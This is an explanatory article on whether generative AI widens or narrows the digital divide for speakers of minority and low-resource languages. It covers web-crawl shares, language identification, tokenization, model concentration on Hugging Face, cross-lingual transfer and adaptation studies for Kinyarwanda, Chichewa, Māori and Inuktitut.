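# The digital language divide: does generative AI widen or narrow it for speakers of minority languages?

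## What the divide is and how a language model learns a language

The digital language divide is the difference between languages in the digital content, tools and AI performance available to their speakers. A study in Rwanda measured the difference in performance for large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers and had five LLMs answer them. Experts scored a sample of the answers out of 5. In English all five models were usable, and the best, Google's Gemini-2, averaged 4.56. In Kinyarwanda, the language of nearly everyone in Rwanda, a medical model called Meditron-70B produced nothing usable. The other four scored an average of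 0.15 points lower than in English, but still outscored the local doctors and nurses.

The gap is wider on a harder test. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then scored how much of the meaning survived, from 0 to 1. Averaged over all the models, German scored 0.88 and Fijian 0.29. These averages include models from as early as 2024, and the best recent ones score about 0.74 on low-resource languages as a group.

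### Low-resource, minority and endangered

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech to train AI on, however many people speak it. A minority language has fewer speakers in its country than the dominant language. An endangered language is one that fewer and fewer parents pass on to their children.

Researchers use "low-resource" more loosely than this. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of how papers define the term, found four meanings: a language's political and financial history, its human and digital resources, artifacts such as dictionaries and datasets, and how much say a community has over technology in its language. Claims about endangerment can be loose too. *What do we know about the language extinction rate?* traces the familiar claim that a language dies every two weeks to an illustration. In 1992 the linguist Michael Krauss warned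 that 3,000 languages could die out during the twenty-first century, judging by whether children were still learning them. David Crystal spread that number evenly over a hundred years in a 2000 book, and later writers repeated the result as if someone had measured it.

The three labels often don't apply to the same languages. Some low-resource languages have very many speakers. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Closing the Digital Divide in AI* (2025), gives the example of Swahili, which has 200 million speakers but still too little digitized material. Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region, is a more extreme case. When Kornai looked for it online for *Digital Language Death* (2013), it had 3.76 million speakers and its own radio and television, and nobody counted it as endangered. Yet a web crawl found only three documents in Kanuri, with fewer than 5,000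 words in all, and Wikipedia had closed its Kanuri edition for lack of content and contributors.

Other languages are small but have a rich state behind them. Koyejo contrasts Welsh with Swahili because Welsh has far fewer speakers but is far better documented. The Sámi languages of northern Europe have only tens of thousands of speakers in total, yet Norway pays for keyboards and spellcheckers for them. Welsh and the Sámi languages are vulnerable minority languages, but they have more digital support than many national languages in Africa. A rich state does not guarantee such support, however. Kornai's analysis placed Breton, a regional language of France, among languages that survive online mainly as heritage.

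Some small languages have almost no text. Slave, an Indigenous language of northwestern Canada, had about 3,500 speakers in 2006 and, when Kornai checked, not even a trial Wikipedia. Small languages that aren't minority languages can be in nearly the same position. Fijian and Dzongkha, the national languages of Fiji and Bhutan, each account for about one web page in a million.

### Serving speakers and serving languages

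Many speakers of minority languages are bilingual, so whether a chatbot serves a community depends on whether we mean its speakers or its language. A Breton speaker who asks a chatbot every question in French gets answers as good as anyone in Paris does, but the exchange neither uses nor supports Breton.

The Rwandan study shows how this can split a single workforce. Clinicians could write their answers in English or Kinyarwanda. Doctors preferred English, probably because they had trained in it, and nurses preferred Kinyarwanda. Community health workers had recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda. An English-only model would suit the doctors well enough but leave out many of the people it was meant to help.

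A language can fall out of use online even when its speakers are prosperous, connected and fully served, as has happened in Norway. Norwegian has two official written forms, Bokmål and Nynorsk, with roughly seven users of Bokmål for every user of Nynorsk. Nynorsk users were writing online in Bokmål. When Kornai crawled Norwegian websites, he found about 62 words of Bokmål for every word of Nynorsk, and much of the Nynorsk came from government pages that have to appear in both forms.

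A language can also have online content but no native speakers, as Classical Chinese did in 2013, when its Wikipedia had nearly 3,000 articles. Evidence that AI works in a language is therefore not evidence that people use it in that language. A model's high test score in Welsh means that people could use it in Welsh, but doesn't show whether they do. Even if many people in Wales use AI, they might use it almost entirely in English.

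### From web page to chatbot answer

An LLM learns most of what it can do in a language from text that its developers gathered from the web. Commercial developers publish little about how they prepare this text, but *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) documents an open version of the process for more than 1,000 languages. Nearly every step can put a small language at a disadvantage.

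**Collection.** The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Burkert and colleagues set each language's share of the March 2026 crawl beside its number of speakers, first and second language together:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of pages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06 |
| German | 135 | 5.98 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049 |
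| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038 |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010 |
| Assamese | 23.6 | 0.004 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003 |
| Maltese | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001 |
| Dzongkha | 0.17 | 0.0001 |

Per speaker, Icelandic has roughly 400 times as many web pages as Kinyarwanda. The World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* also reports that the languages of poorer countries are underrepresented online, even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers. Tagalog's share is tiny partly because bilingual Filipinos write so much of the Philippine web in English.

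These shares are rough. They record the main language of each page, as identified by a program that, according to Common Crawl, can recognize only 160 languages. Any other language automatically gets a share of zero, and Burkert and colleagues think the program undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts such as Assamese and Dzongkha. W3Techs (2026), which counts websites rather than pages, puts English at 49.7%. None of this comes close to explaining a gap of five orders of magnitude between English and Fijian.

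Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers for the addresses of web pages in languages other than English. Vaughan, an engineer there, reports more than 4,700 additions from 67 people. This is a useful start for languages the crawler has missed, though volunteers cannot point it to text that nobody has put online.

**Sorting by language.** Next, a classifier predicts the language of each page, mostly from short sequences of letters. If it has no label for a language, that language's pages are either lost or filed under another language. Even when a label exists, errors affect small languages most. Suppose a crawl holds a million pages in a large language and 100 in a close relative, and the classifier mislabels one in a thousand of the large language's pages as the small one. The small language's collection then contains 1,000 foreign pages and at most 100 of its own, so more than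 90% of it is in the wrong language. Penedo and colleagues found contamination on that scale in some collections, and above 10% in about a third of some 1,900 languages. They removed much of it by checking for words common in one language and rare in others.

Language classifiers can make mistakes that look absurd. Common Crawl's blog post *CommonLID* (2026) gives an English citation about the names of Nigerian states that was labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a scrap of a French accommodation review that was labelled as Maltese. The research paper behind the post, also called *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), suggests that such errors are common. Volunteers labelled web text in 109 language varieties, and the researchers tested eight widely used classifiers on it. They scored each with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls when a tool misses text in a language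 or wrongly assigns other text to it. The best average was 79.3, counting only the languages each tool covers. GlotLID, the tool with the widest coverage, scored 93.0 on Bible text and 68.6 on web text. The two tests covered different sets of languages, but the Bible score probably overstates the tool's accuracy anyway, because it was also trained on the Bible for many small languages.

**Cleaning.** Developers then remove near-duplicate pages and use rules of thumb to discard junk, such as pages that repeat themselves too much or contain too few of a language's most common words. In the FineWeb2 experiments, removing duplicates had no consistent effect on small languages. The junk rules are riskier because developers have mostly tuned them on English. Penedo and colleagues adjusted theirs to each language automatically, often using statistics from its Wikipedia, but found that some Wikipedias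 contained so much English that English words appeared in the lists of common words. They could test the results in only 14 languages, all with far more text than Fijian.

FineWeb2 covers 1,868 combinations of language and script, but only 203 have at least 10,000 documents, and 642 have 100 or fewer. In 70% of the combinations, more than half the documents come from sites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia. Training data like this contains a good deal of scripture and encyclopedia prose but very few examples of how people talk, argue or ask for help.

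**Cutting text into tokens.** A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. A component called the tokenizer splits text into these tokens, using a vocabulary that developers build from strings that occur often in their text. Common English words tend to get one token each, while words in languages that are rarer in that text tend to be split into several. In the Rwandan study, the average answer took 1,173 tokens in Kinyarwanda and 905 in English, although the word counts were similar. Users pay by the token, so an answer in Kinyarwanda costs more. Less Kinyarwanda also fits into the limited amount of text a model can handle at once.

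A language model learns by repeatedly predicting the next token in a piece of text, while the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more likely. A language that supplies one page in a million has little influence on those numbers, though the model can partly make up for this by using what it learned from related languages (cross-lingual transfer). Across the 29 languages in M-GATE, translation quality rose with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl (a correlation of 0.86), so each tenfold increase in share went with a roughly similar improvement in quality.

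Maltese scores around 0.74, well above the trend, even though its share of the web is about the same as Kinyarwanda's. Burkert and colleagues point to its status as an official language of the European Union, which brings institutional investment and a supply of carefully translated text. Raw web volume is a good predictor of a language's score, but strong institutional support can raise the score above what volume alone would predict.

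After this first round of training, a model can continue a text but is still poor at answering questions. Developers train it further on sample answers and on people's judgments about which answers are better. According to Burkert and colleagues, ten of the 30 languages they studied get dedicated training of this kind from every major developer. Korean and Arabic are among the ten, while Czech and Indonesian, which have more pages in Common Crawl, are not. So how much of this training a language gets depends on where companies choose to invest as well as on how much text exists. The workers who help with this training may speak languages that need it, but Okolo and Tano (2024), in *Closing the gap*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, note that many annotators in poorer countries work in English or another dominant language, so their own languages gain nothing from the work.

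### From digital language death to chatbots

Concern about the digital language divide predates chatbots. Linguists had long recognized three signs that a language is dying: other languages replace it in whole areas of life, such as commerce; young people stop respecting it; and new speakers master only a simplified version. Kornai's 2013 paper applied these signs to the internet. In Kornai's terms, a language "ascends" digitally when its native speakers use it for messages, business and everything else they do online; archived recordings do not count.

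Kornai gathered data on some 8,400 languages, including ancient and invented ones, and trained statistical classifiers to sort them by digital vitality. The inputs included how securely people still spoke each language, how many speakers it had, the quality of its Wikipedia and whether it had a spellchecker. Fewer than 5% looked capable of ascending to digital use. Kornai considered the loss beyond repair, writing that "the deed is already done." Prospects were especially poor for languages whose speakers also had a thriving alternative, including every minority language of the British Isles.

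The overall result held up when Kornai changed the hand-picked examples used to train the classifiers. The data were weaker because they came almost entirely from public text and left out mobile phones, a serious omission for countries where people mainly go online by phone. In the forecast, Kornai also assumed that each language would need its own tools, built over many years by its own trained specialists. Machine translation at the time needed about a billion words of text in each language.

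That assumption looked much less secure after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. General-purpose models could work in languages for which nobody had designed a product. The Rwandan team began translating its questions with a purpose-built Kinyarwanda system, then switched to OpenAI's GPT-4o for the rest after finding that it translated well enough. Linguists checked the output of both. However, Kornai's test was whether speakers use their language online, and a model's ability to write Kinyarwanda does not show whether they do.

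There are three main views of what generative AI does to the divide. One is that AI widens it, because models work best in the languages with the most text. Koyejo expects speakers of other languages to fall further behind as jobs and health care come to depend on AI. Another view is that AI narrows the divide, because a single model can apply what it learned from large languages to small ones, providing tools that nobody would have paid to build for each language separately. A third, close to the position of Okolo and Tano, is that the technology matters less than who funds the work on a language and whether its speakers control what happens to it.

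## The case that AI widens the divide

People who expect generative AI to widen the divide mostly argue that languages that start ahead gain more from each round of AI development than languages that start behind. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) describes this as a feedback loop. When a language has little text online, models learn it badly. Its speakers get poor answers, so they use the language less online and write less new text in it, and companies see less reason to invest in it. The next model then learns from a web in which the language has an even smaller share.

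The gap between English and small languages could widen even if models improve in both every year, because they may improve faster in English. Khanna and Li expect the loop to speed up language shift, a community's move from its own language to a dominant one, as young people conclude that they need the dominant language to earn a living.

### How much of the loop is observed

The link between scarce text and poor answers has the most evidence. In M-GATE, translation quality rose with a language's share of the web. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a sharp drop in performance on low-resource languages. The drop is severe in African languages such as Amharic and Sepedi, which have little text and complex word forms that tokenizers handle badly.

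Outsiders cannot check this against the training data of commercial models. *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026) compares how much usable text researchers could get from an OpenAI model and a Google model in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin. The gap between the languages is most likely due to training data, since the BBC and Voice of America both publish in Hausa, while Fongbe hardly appears online. But neither company discloses how much text in each language it trained its models on.

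It is harder to establish whether poor answers drive people away from a language. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) studied 54,841 people who used Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English tended to exceed the share of the population that knows English. In Europe and the Americas, it was generally smaller. They also compared each language's use with the average score of 15 models on MMLU-ProX, a test that puts the same questions in many languages. Languages scoring below about 65 were rarely used, generally less than a hundredth as much as English. Above 65, use tended to rise with the score. The African languages tested averaged 41.3, and African languages were almost absent from the conversations.

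The loop would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Schoolwork was the leading use in most countries, especially poor ones, and many African students learn in English. Early users in poor countries were probably also better educated than their neighbours, and so more likely to know English. Daepp and Slaughter also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, so their data miss people who tried Copilot in Yoruba, got nonsense and gave up before reaching five. They make no causal claim, and suggest that a better test would be whether people use a language more after a company releases a model that handles it better.

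In *Mind the Gap! Choice Independence in Using Multilingual LLMs*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2025) ran an experiment, though with two large languages, English and Spanish. Participants wrote an advertisement for the World Wildlife Fund in each language with an AI assistant. Those who began in Spanish, which the researchers treated as the assistant's weaker language, relied on it less when they moved on to English. So a disappointing experience in one language seems to put people off AI in another, which might slow the spread of AI among speakers of small languages. This differs somewhat from the loop, in which speakers take their questions to English, because these participants became less keen on the assistant in English too.

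In *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a conceptual paper about the Hakka language in Taiwan, Chang (2026) hypothesizes that when AI performs worse in a minority language, people who can and want to use that language switch to the dominant one more often. Researchers testing this would need to account for people's fluency, the task and their earlier preferences. Chang also warns against treating all switching as harm, since multilingual people often change languages for reasons of their own.

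The rest of the loop is mostly assumed. A chatbot conversation in Hakka adds nothing to the public web unless somebody publishes it, so a fall in chatbot use would shrink the supply of web text only if people also wrote less Hakka in public. Khanna and Li acknowledge that a community may write a lot in private messages, which never reach the collections that developers crawl. The effect on investment is more plausible, because a company with few users in a language has little commercial reason to improve its product in that language. But few of a language's speakers may use AI because they are poor or offline. Evidence for the loop would have to show investment falling after use does.

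According to *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025), more and more AI-generated text will end up in training data, so small distortions will accumulate from one model to the next. Chang connects this to the loop, since later models will have less of a minority language's variety to learn from if people write less in it and reuse more AI text. Chang cites experiments in which models trained repeatedly on AI text lost diversity, but notes that how this relates to what communities do is an open question. Human correction, new data collection or institutional support could interrupt the process.

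### Concentration on Hugging Face

Khanna and Li say they have no data over time, so they cannot show whether the gaps are growing. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, do have such data for 6,003 languages, each with at least one recorded word. They counted the models and datasets listed for each language on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, in snapshots that the Wayback Machine, a web archive, saved each December from 2020 to 2024.

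They ranked the languages from most models to fewest and found that the number of models at rank k follows a power law, proportional to 1/k^α. A larger α means a steeper fall. When α is 1, a pattern known as Zipf's law, the second language has half as many models as the first and the tenth has a tenth as many.

Occhini and colleagues found an exponent of 0.89 for the top languages and 1.69 past about rank 116. Near the top, then, doubling the rank divides the number of models by about 1.9 (2^0.89). Further down, it divides the number by about 3.2 (2^1.69). If the fitted line gave the top language 10,000 models, it would give the others roughly these numbers:

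| Rank | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1,290 |
| 116 | 145 |
| 500 | 12 |
| 1,160 | 3 |

If the gentler slope had continued all the way down the ranking, the language at rank 1,160 would have about 19 models instead of three. English has about ten times as many models as Zipf's law would predict.

Occhini and colleagues put the Gini coefficient for this concentration at 0.910, where 0 means every language has the same number of models and a value close to 1 means a single language has them all. English gained up to 50,000 new models in a year, while languages at the bottom, such as Kwangali in Namibia and Wolaytta in Ethiopia, gained about four. Occhini and colleagues see a self-reinforcing cycle in these figures, in which languages that already have digital infrastructure attract most of the new investment.

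### Is the inequality growing?

Occhini and colleagues describe the divides as "widening exponentially rather than narrowing." The absolute gap has certainly grown, but absolute gaps usually grow when everything is growing. If the number of English models rises from 100,000 to 150,000 while the number for a small language rises from two to six, the gap widens by almost 50,000 models. But the small language's total has tripled while English's has grown by half, so the small language has caught up a little in relative terms.

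A Gini coefficient for each year would show whether relative inequality had risen, but Occhini and colleagues do not report one. They test a "rich-get-richer" hypothesis, which they count as supported if the number of models falls significantly as rank increases. Because they had sorted the languages from most models to fewest, this result was almost guaranteed. It shows that the distribution is unequal, but not that inequality is growing.

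They also measure how far languages typically stray from an exact Zipf pattern each year. For models, this measure rose from 0.42 in 2020 to 1.13 in 2023, then fell to 0.67 in 2024. This doesn't settle the matter either, because a distribution can stray from Zipf's law by being more equal or less equal.

The case that the gap is widening in relative terms is stronger for English alone. Occhini and colleagues report that the number of English models grew faster than Zipf's law would predict, while French, Spanish and Chinese stayed closer to its prediction. So English seems to have increased its lead over the other large languages as well as the small ones.

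An audit of 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024 suggests that relative inequality between languages in training data has persisted rather than grown. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, found that the number of languages covered rose past 600, helped by a few large multilingual collections. But the Gini coefficients for languages in text and speech data did not change significantly after 2013, because most new datasets still covered a single language. The only measure that improved was the balance between language families in text. However, the audit could not cover companies' private data, and its text datasets were mostly for the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

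The relative gap probably matters more for quality than the absolute gap. The logarithmic trend in M-GATE suggests that ratios between languages' web shares matter more than differences. Occhini and colleagues call English over-resourced and expect diminishing returns from further models. If so, 50,000 more English models in a year may do little to improve answers for English speakers.

### Effort and quality

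A count of models measures how much effort developers have put into a language, and only indirectly how well AI works in it. Much of that effort goes into variants of the same few systems. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traces how developers on Hugging Face adapt existing models to make new ones. Large base models tend to list many languages, while the models adapted from them list one or a handful, most often English. A base model that lists 50 languages adds one to the count for each of them. Every English adaptation then adds one to English alone, which widens the gap in the count even though the base model works as well as before in the other 49 languages.

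The count also leaves out closed commercial models, because developers cannot download them from Hugging Face. These include Google's Gemini, which did best in the Rwandan study. A nurse in Kigali who uses Gemini in Kinyarwanda is no worse off when someone uploads another English variant of an open model.

Occhini and colleagues repeated the analysis using only models declared to be monolingual, and the Gini coefficient rose from 0.910 to 0.966, so multilingual models do not cause the concentration. They make the distribution more even, which favours the view that AI narrows the divide. However, the result does not show how well a multilingual model works in each of its listed languages.

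To address quality, the researchers looked at benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions for comparing models or languages. They searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language technology research, and examined 7,417 papers whose titles mentioned a dataset, corpus, benchmark or shared task. Languages with few models also tended to have few benchmarks. Beyond about rank 196, a language was more likely than not to have no benchmarks.

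This check shows that the concentration is not limited to Hugging Face. But publishing a benchmark is another kind of effort, and when a language has no benchmark, the quality of models in that language is unknown rather than poor. The search was also deliberately strict, so it will have missed some benchmarks. The lack of tests is still a problem for speakers, because developers have no routine way to notice when a model fails in those languages.

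### Large languages with few models

Occhini and colleagues found only a weak tendency for languages with more speakers to have more models, which suggests that developers do not closely follow demand. Among 1,732 languages with at least one model, a language with ten times as many speakers as another had, on average, about twice as many models. Speaker numbers accounted for 30% of the variation, and slightly less when the researchers left out the 20 most widely spoken languages.

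Nigerian Pidgin, with about 85 million speakers, and Wu Chinese, with about 80 million, had ten models each. Chittagonian, a language of Bangladesh with about 13 million speakers, had one. Breton, with about 200,000 speakers, had as many models as Igbo, which has about 31 million.

Languages with unusually many models for their size are overwhelmingly European. They include Finnish, three Sámi languages and Ingrian, a language related to Finnish. Occhini and colleagues attribute this to Europe's institutional support for minority languages. Latin, Ancient Greek and Old English also have unusually many models, probably because scholars value them and their texts are out of copyright. These advantages don't extend to most small languages in rich countries outside Europe. In Nigeria, 14.7% of languages are covered by at least one model, compared with 14% in the United States and 6.8% in Australia.

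Lack of text, where the loop starts, does not explain all these gaps. Occhini and colleagues also built an index of how ready each language is for AI, and identified 597 languages, mostly in Africa and Asia, that have the foundations for AI but fewer than three models or other language technologies each. In a summary of the study, Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired AI attributes such gaps to a lack of targeted investment, often because people do not consider these languages prestigious (CHIA, 2026).

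Khanna and Li give large, neglected languages the central place in their argument. They compare Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers and very little digital content, with Icelandic, which has about 320,000 speakers and a great deal. They gave 7,613 languages two scores. One, "vitality", combines the number of first-language speakers with how securely people pass the language on and use it in institutions. The other, "digitality", combines its presence in Common Crawl, Wikipedia, Hugging Face and online language archives. They then sorted the languages into four groups:

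| Group | Vitality | Digitality | Share of languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongholds | High | High | 33 |
| Digital Echoes | Low | High | 6 |
| Fading Voices | Low | Low | 36 |
| Invisible Giants | High | Low | 27 |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent. Digital Echoes are languages whose online presence outlasts everyday speech, often because of religion, scholarship or a diaspora. There are about 2,000 Invisible Giants, concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. Khanna and Li trace this pattern to colonial rule, which ranked local languages below European ones. Western developers later built keyboards, text encoding and search engines mainly for Western languages. Khanna and Li therefore object to the term "low-resource", which makes scarcity sound like a property of the language, and prefer "systematically under-resourced".

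The group's name is misleading because few of its members are giants. Khanna and Li describe them as languages with millions of speakers, but a language qualifies if its vitality is above the middle of the range. By the reported shares, about 60% of all languages, more than 4,500, have high vitality, while only around 400 have a million or more speakers. Most of the 2,000 languages in the group must therefore be much smaller than Javanese. They may still be secure in daily life and almost absent online, which is a real gap.

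The colonial explanation is also hard to separate from others. The two scores include neither income nor internet access, and poverty today would produce much the same map, whether or not colonial rule helped cause that poverty. Javanese also faces strong competition from Indonesian, the national language, which many Javanese speakers can read and write. They may be well served online in Indonesian and use little Javanese there, so a shortage of Javanese web pages does not mean that they are missing from the web.

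### Faster than phones

Occhini and colleagues also compared the spread of conversational AI with that of mobile phones, personal computers, fixed broadband and electric vehicles. For 2020 to 2024, they added up the speakers of every language covered by at least one ready-to-use conversational model. They then fitted a Gompertz curve, which describes a common pattern in which a technology spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the market fills. The older technologies followed this pattern, but conversational AI's coverage rose sharply almost immediately before growth slowed.

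Occhini and colleagues interpret the slowdown as a kind of lock-in. They argue that breakthroughs in English and other dominant languages gave those languages a large early lead, and that developers now prefer refining their existing models to reaching more languages. They also argue that big companies' multilingual products have drawn money away from work with individual communities, because funders consider those products good enough.

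However, the comparison mixes two different measures. The phone figures count people who have a phone, while the AI figures count people who speak a language that some model covers, whether or not they have ever used the model or would find it any good. The AI figures also count a bilingual person once for each covered language. Manufacturers sell phones one at a time, but an AI company can add dozens of languages in a single release, so a sudden early jump in the AI figures is unsurprising.

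The slowdown also has a simpler explanation. Once models cover the largest languages, each additional language adds few speakers. The curve would look much the same if AI had quickly reached the languages that most people speak but left out thousands of small ones, which make up most of the world's languages.

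## The case that AI narrows the divide

Another argument that AI narrows the divide is that a company can add dozens of languages in a single release. When specialists had to build every tool for each language, few companies would pay for a translator or speech recognizer that served 50,000 people. A general-purpose model can reuse what it learned from widely spoken languages, so each extra language costs less to support. In an interview with Stanford University (2025), one expert said that theory and practice both suggest models improve faster when they share information across languages. In Microsoft's *Giving every language a voice* (2026), Juan Lavista Ferres, who runs the company's AI for Good Lab, says people "shouldn't need to learn another language to use" AI.

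Speech recognition in Fongbe is a good example of the progress so far. *From Speech to Text Corpora* (2026) compares three systems on the same test. A system built for Fongbe in 2016 got 44% of the words wrong. A multilingual model from Meta got 24% wrong, and 9.5% after further training on Fongbe. The 2026 team could start from a model already trained on a large amount of human speech.

### How one language helps another

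Training a model on text in any language adjusts the same internal numbers. A page of Portuguese can therefore improve the model's predictions in Galician, because the two languages share much of their vocabulary and grammar. Facts and skills can carry over too. A model that learned about malaria treatment from English pages may be able to explain it in Galician, even if no Galician page explains it. This effect, called cross-lingual transfer, needs no work aimed specifically at Galician.

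*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) surveys what helps and hinders transfer between languages. Transfer works best when the languages are related or have similar grammar. A shared script also helps, and developers can sometimes improve results by rewriting a language in a script the model handles better. But languages also compete for space in the model. As more of them share the same parameters, performance in each tends to fall, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. The drop is largest for small languages that are unlike the others. Giving some languages their own part of the model reduces this competition.

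Transfer also helps a model read a small language more than it helps the model write one. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026), in *Omnilingual MT*, compared translation in both directions at Meta. They used chrF++, a score out of 100 for how closely the letters and words of a translation match a human version. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, scored as follows on languages with different amounts of translated text:

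| Translated text available | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65.3 | 62.6 |
| Low | 34.8 | 24.0 |
| Very low | 27.4 | 14.8 |

The gap between scores for translating from a language and translating into it grows from about 3 points to more than 12 as text in that language becomes scarcer, although scores in different target languages are not strictly comparable. A reader can guess an unfamiliar word from its context or from a similar word in another language, but a writer has to produce the right word with the right ending. So a chatbot may understand a question in a small language and still be unable to answer in it.

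### Difficult languages or poor design?

Shani and colleagues conclude that the languages in which models do worse are rarely inherently harder to learn, and that most of the gap comes from choices developers make. The cause partly determines how far AI can narrow the divide, because a gap due to inherent difficulty would be hard to close.

One of these choices is how to measure text. Computers usually store an English letter in one byte, an Arabic letter in two and a Chinese character in three. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, a single written unit can combine several characters of three bytes each. A model trained on the same number of bytes of English and Hindi therefore has much less Hindi to learn from.

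Language models have done worse in languages whose words take many forms, but researchers have traced much of this gap to tokenizers, which often split words in places that hide their meaningful parts. Shani and colleagues cite a 2018 comparison of 21 languages by Cotterell and colleagues that found the gap. In later work, it shrank considerably when researchers split words more sensibly or gave each language an equal amount of content. Shani and colleagues recommend tokenizers that follow word structure and training mixtures that balance languages by content rather than by tokens.

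However, Shani and colleagues count the amount of text a model is trained on in each language as a design choice. Developers can use more of the Hindi on the web, but they cannot use Fijian text that nobody has written. They also acknowledge that the studies they reviewed may underrepresent languages with very little data. Their conclusion is more encouraging for languages whose existing text developers have used badly than for languages with almost no text.

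### Training a model further

When a language has a moderate amount of text, developers can take a finished multilingual model and continue its training in that language. Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026), in *BYOL*, a project at Microsoft whose name stands for "Bring Your Own Language", tried this with Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and with Māori. They first sorted languages into four tiers by the number of words in FineWeb2:

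| Tier | Words | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-low | Up to 5 million | Translate through English |
| Low | 5 million to 2 billion | Continue training on real and synthetic text |
| Mid | 2 billion to 100 billion | Adapt lightly to particular tasks |
| High | Over 100 billion | Use existing models, which already work well |

Chichewa and Māori are in the low tier. For each, Zamir and colleagues started with Gemma 3, which already knew a little of both languages, and adapted it in four steps:

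1. They collected the language's web pages from FineWeb2 and had an LLM rewrite them to correct errors, improve the structure and remove toxic material.
2. They made synthetic text by running educational English pages through a commercial translator. They mixed this with the real text and with English pages in equal parts, so that the model would not forget its English. The mixture came to 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori.
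3. They trained the model on this mixture, then on sample questions and answers, many of them translated from larger languages.
4. They merged the result with the ordinary chat version of Gemma 3.

The last step was necessary because the specialist model had become worse at many other languages and more likely to produce toxic text in English. Merging sets each internal number to a weighted average of its values in the two models, with 40% of the weight on the ordinary chat model and 60% on the Chichewa specialist. The merge restored most of what the specialist had lost and kept most of the gain in Chichewa.

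Zamir and colleagues tested the models on 12 sets of tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and translation. The average scores out of 100 were:

| Language and model size | Gemma 3 | BYOL |
|---|---|---|
| Chichewa, 4 billion parameters | 36.9 | 50.9 |
| Chichewa, 12 billion parameters | 44.5 | 55.5 |
| Māori, 4 billion parameters | 37.0 | 48.4 |
| Māori, 12 billion parameters | 42.8 | 52.3 |

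The smaller Chichewa model slightly outscored an ordinary Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers). Models with fewer parameters cost less to run, which makes this approach attractive for a country like Malawi.

Nine of the 12 test sets were machine translations, which might favour a model trained on machine-translated text. But the gains also appear on a general-knowledge test translated by professionals, where the larger model improved from 55 to 66 in Chichewa and from 44 to 52 in Māori. It is less clear how these models compare with the best commercial ones. With GPT-5 as the judge, the larger models did about as well as GPT-4o, an older model from 2024.

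Zamir and colleagues also measured how much each part of the training data contributed. Before the training on questions and answers, the smaller Gemma 3 scored 40.0 in Chichewa. Training on unedited Chichewa web pages alone raised this to 48.8, and the full mixture raised it to 51.8. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore came from ordinary Chichewa text, and the rest came from the rewriting and synthetic text. A training method that uses less computing power, because it adjusts only a small set of added parameters, reached at most 49.6.

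The recipe requires a base model with some grasp of the language and a decent translator to produce the synthetic text. Chichewa had both. A language without a translator would have no synthetic text, and the model would learn any errors a poor translator made.

### Translating through English

Zamir and colleagues consider direct training infeasible for languages with fewer than about 5 million words, because the resulting model would produce gibberish. They suggest instead using one program to translate the user's question into English for the LLM and another to translate the LLM's English answer back into the user's language.

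Researchers trained machine translators for Inuktitut, an Inuit language of the Canadian Arctic, on sentences paired with their translations. The sentences came from the proceedings of Nunavut's legislature, children's books and news articles. An LLM matched up the pairs from some of these sources.

The researchers then expanded this material with a technique called back-translation. They used an early version of the Inuktitut-to-English translator to translate Inuktitut sentences that had no English version, then trained the English-to-Inuktitut translator on the resulting pairs. The machine-translated English was rough, but the translator could still learn to write Inuktitut from sentences written by people. They used the same method in reverse for translation into English.

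The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 that counts words and phrases matching a human translation:

| Translator | Into English | Into Inuktitut |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 32.8 | 16.3 |
| Microsoft's commercial translator | 29.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5, given five examples | 14.8 | 5.6 |

Here the small, purpose-built translators did far better than the general model, which complicates the argument that general models make work on individual languages unnecessary. Alastruey and colleagues similarly found that, across many languages, their specialized translation models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched or beat a general model with 70 billion.

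Zamir and colleagues gave three LLMs multiple-choice questions in English and Inuktitut. Accuracy was more than 50% lower in Inuktitut. Translating the Inuktitut questions into English before giving them to the models recovered part of this loss, raising accuracy by 14.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11.5 for GPT-5.

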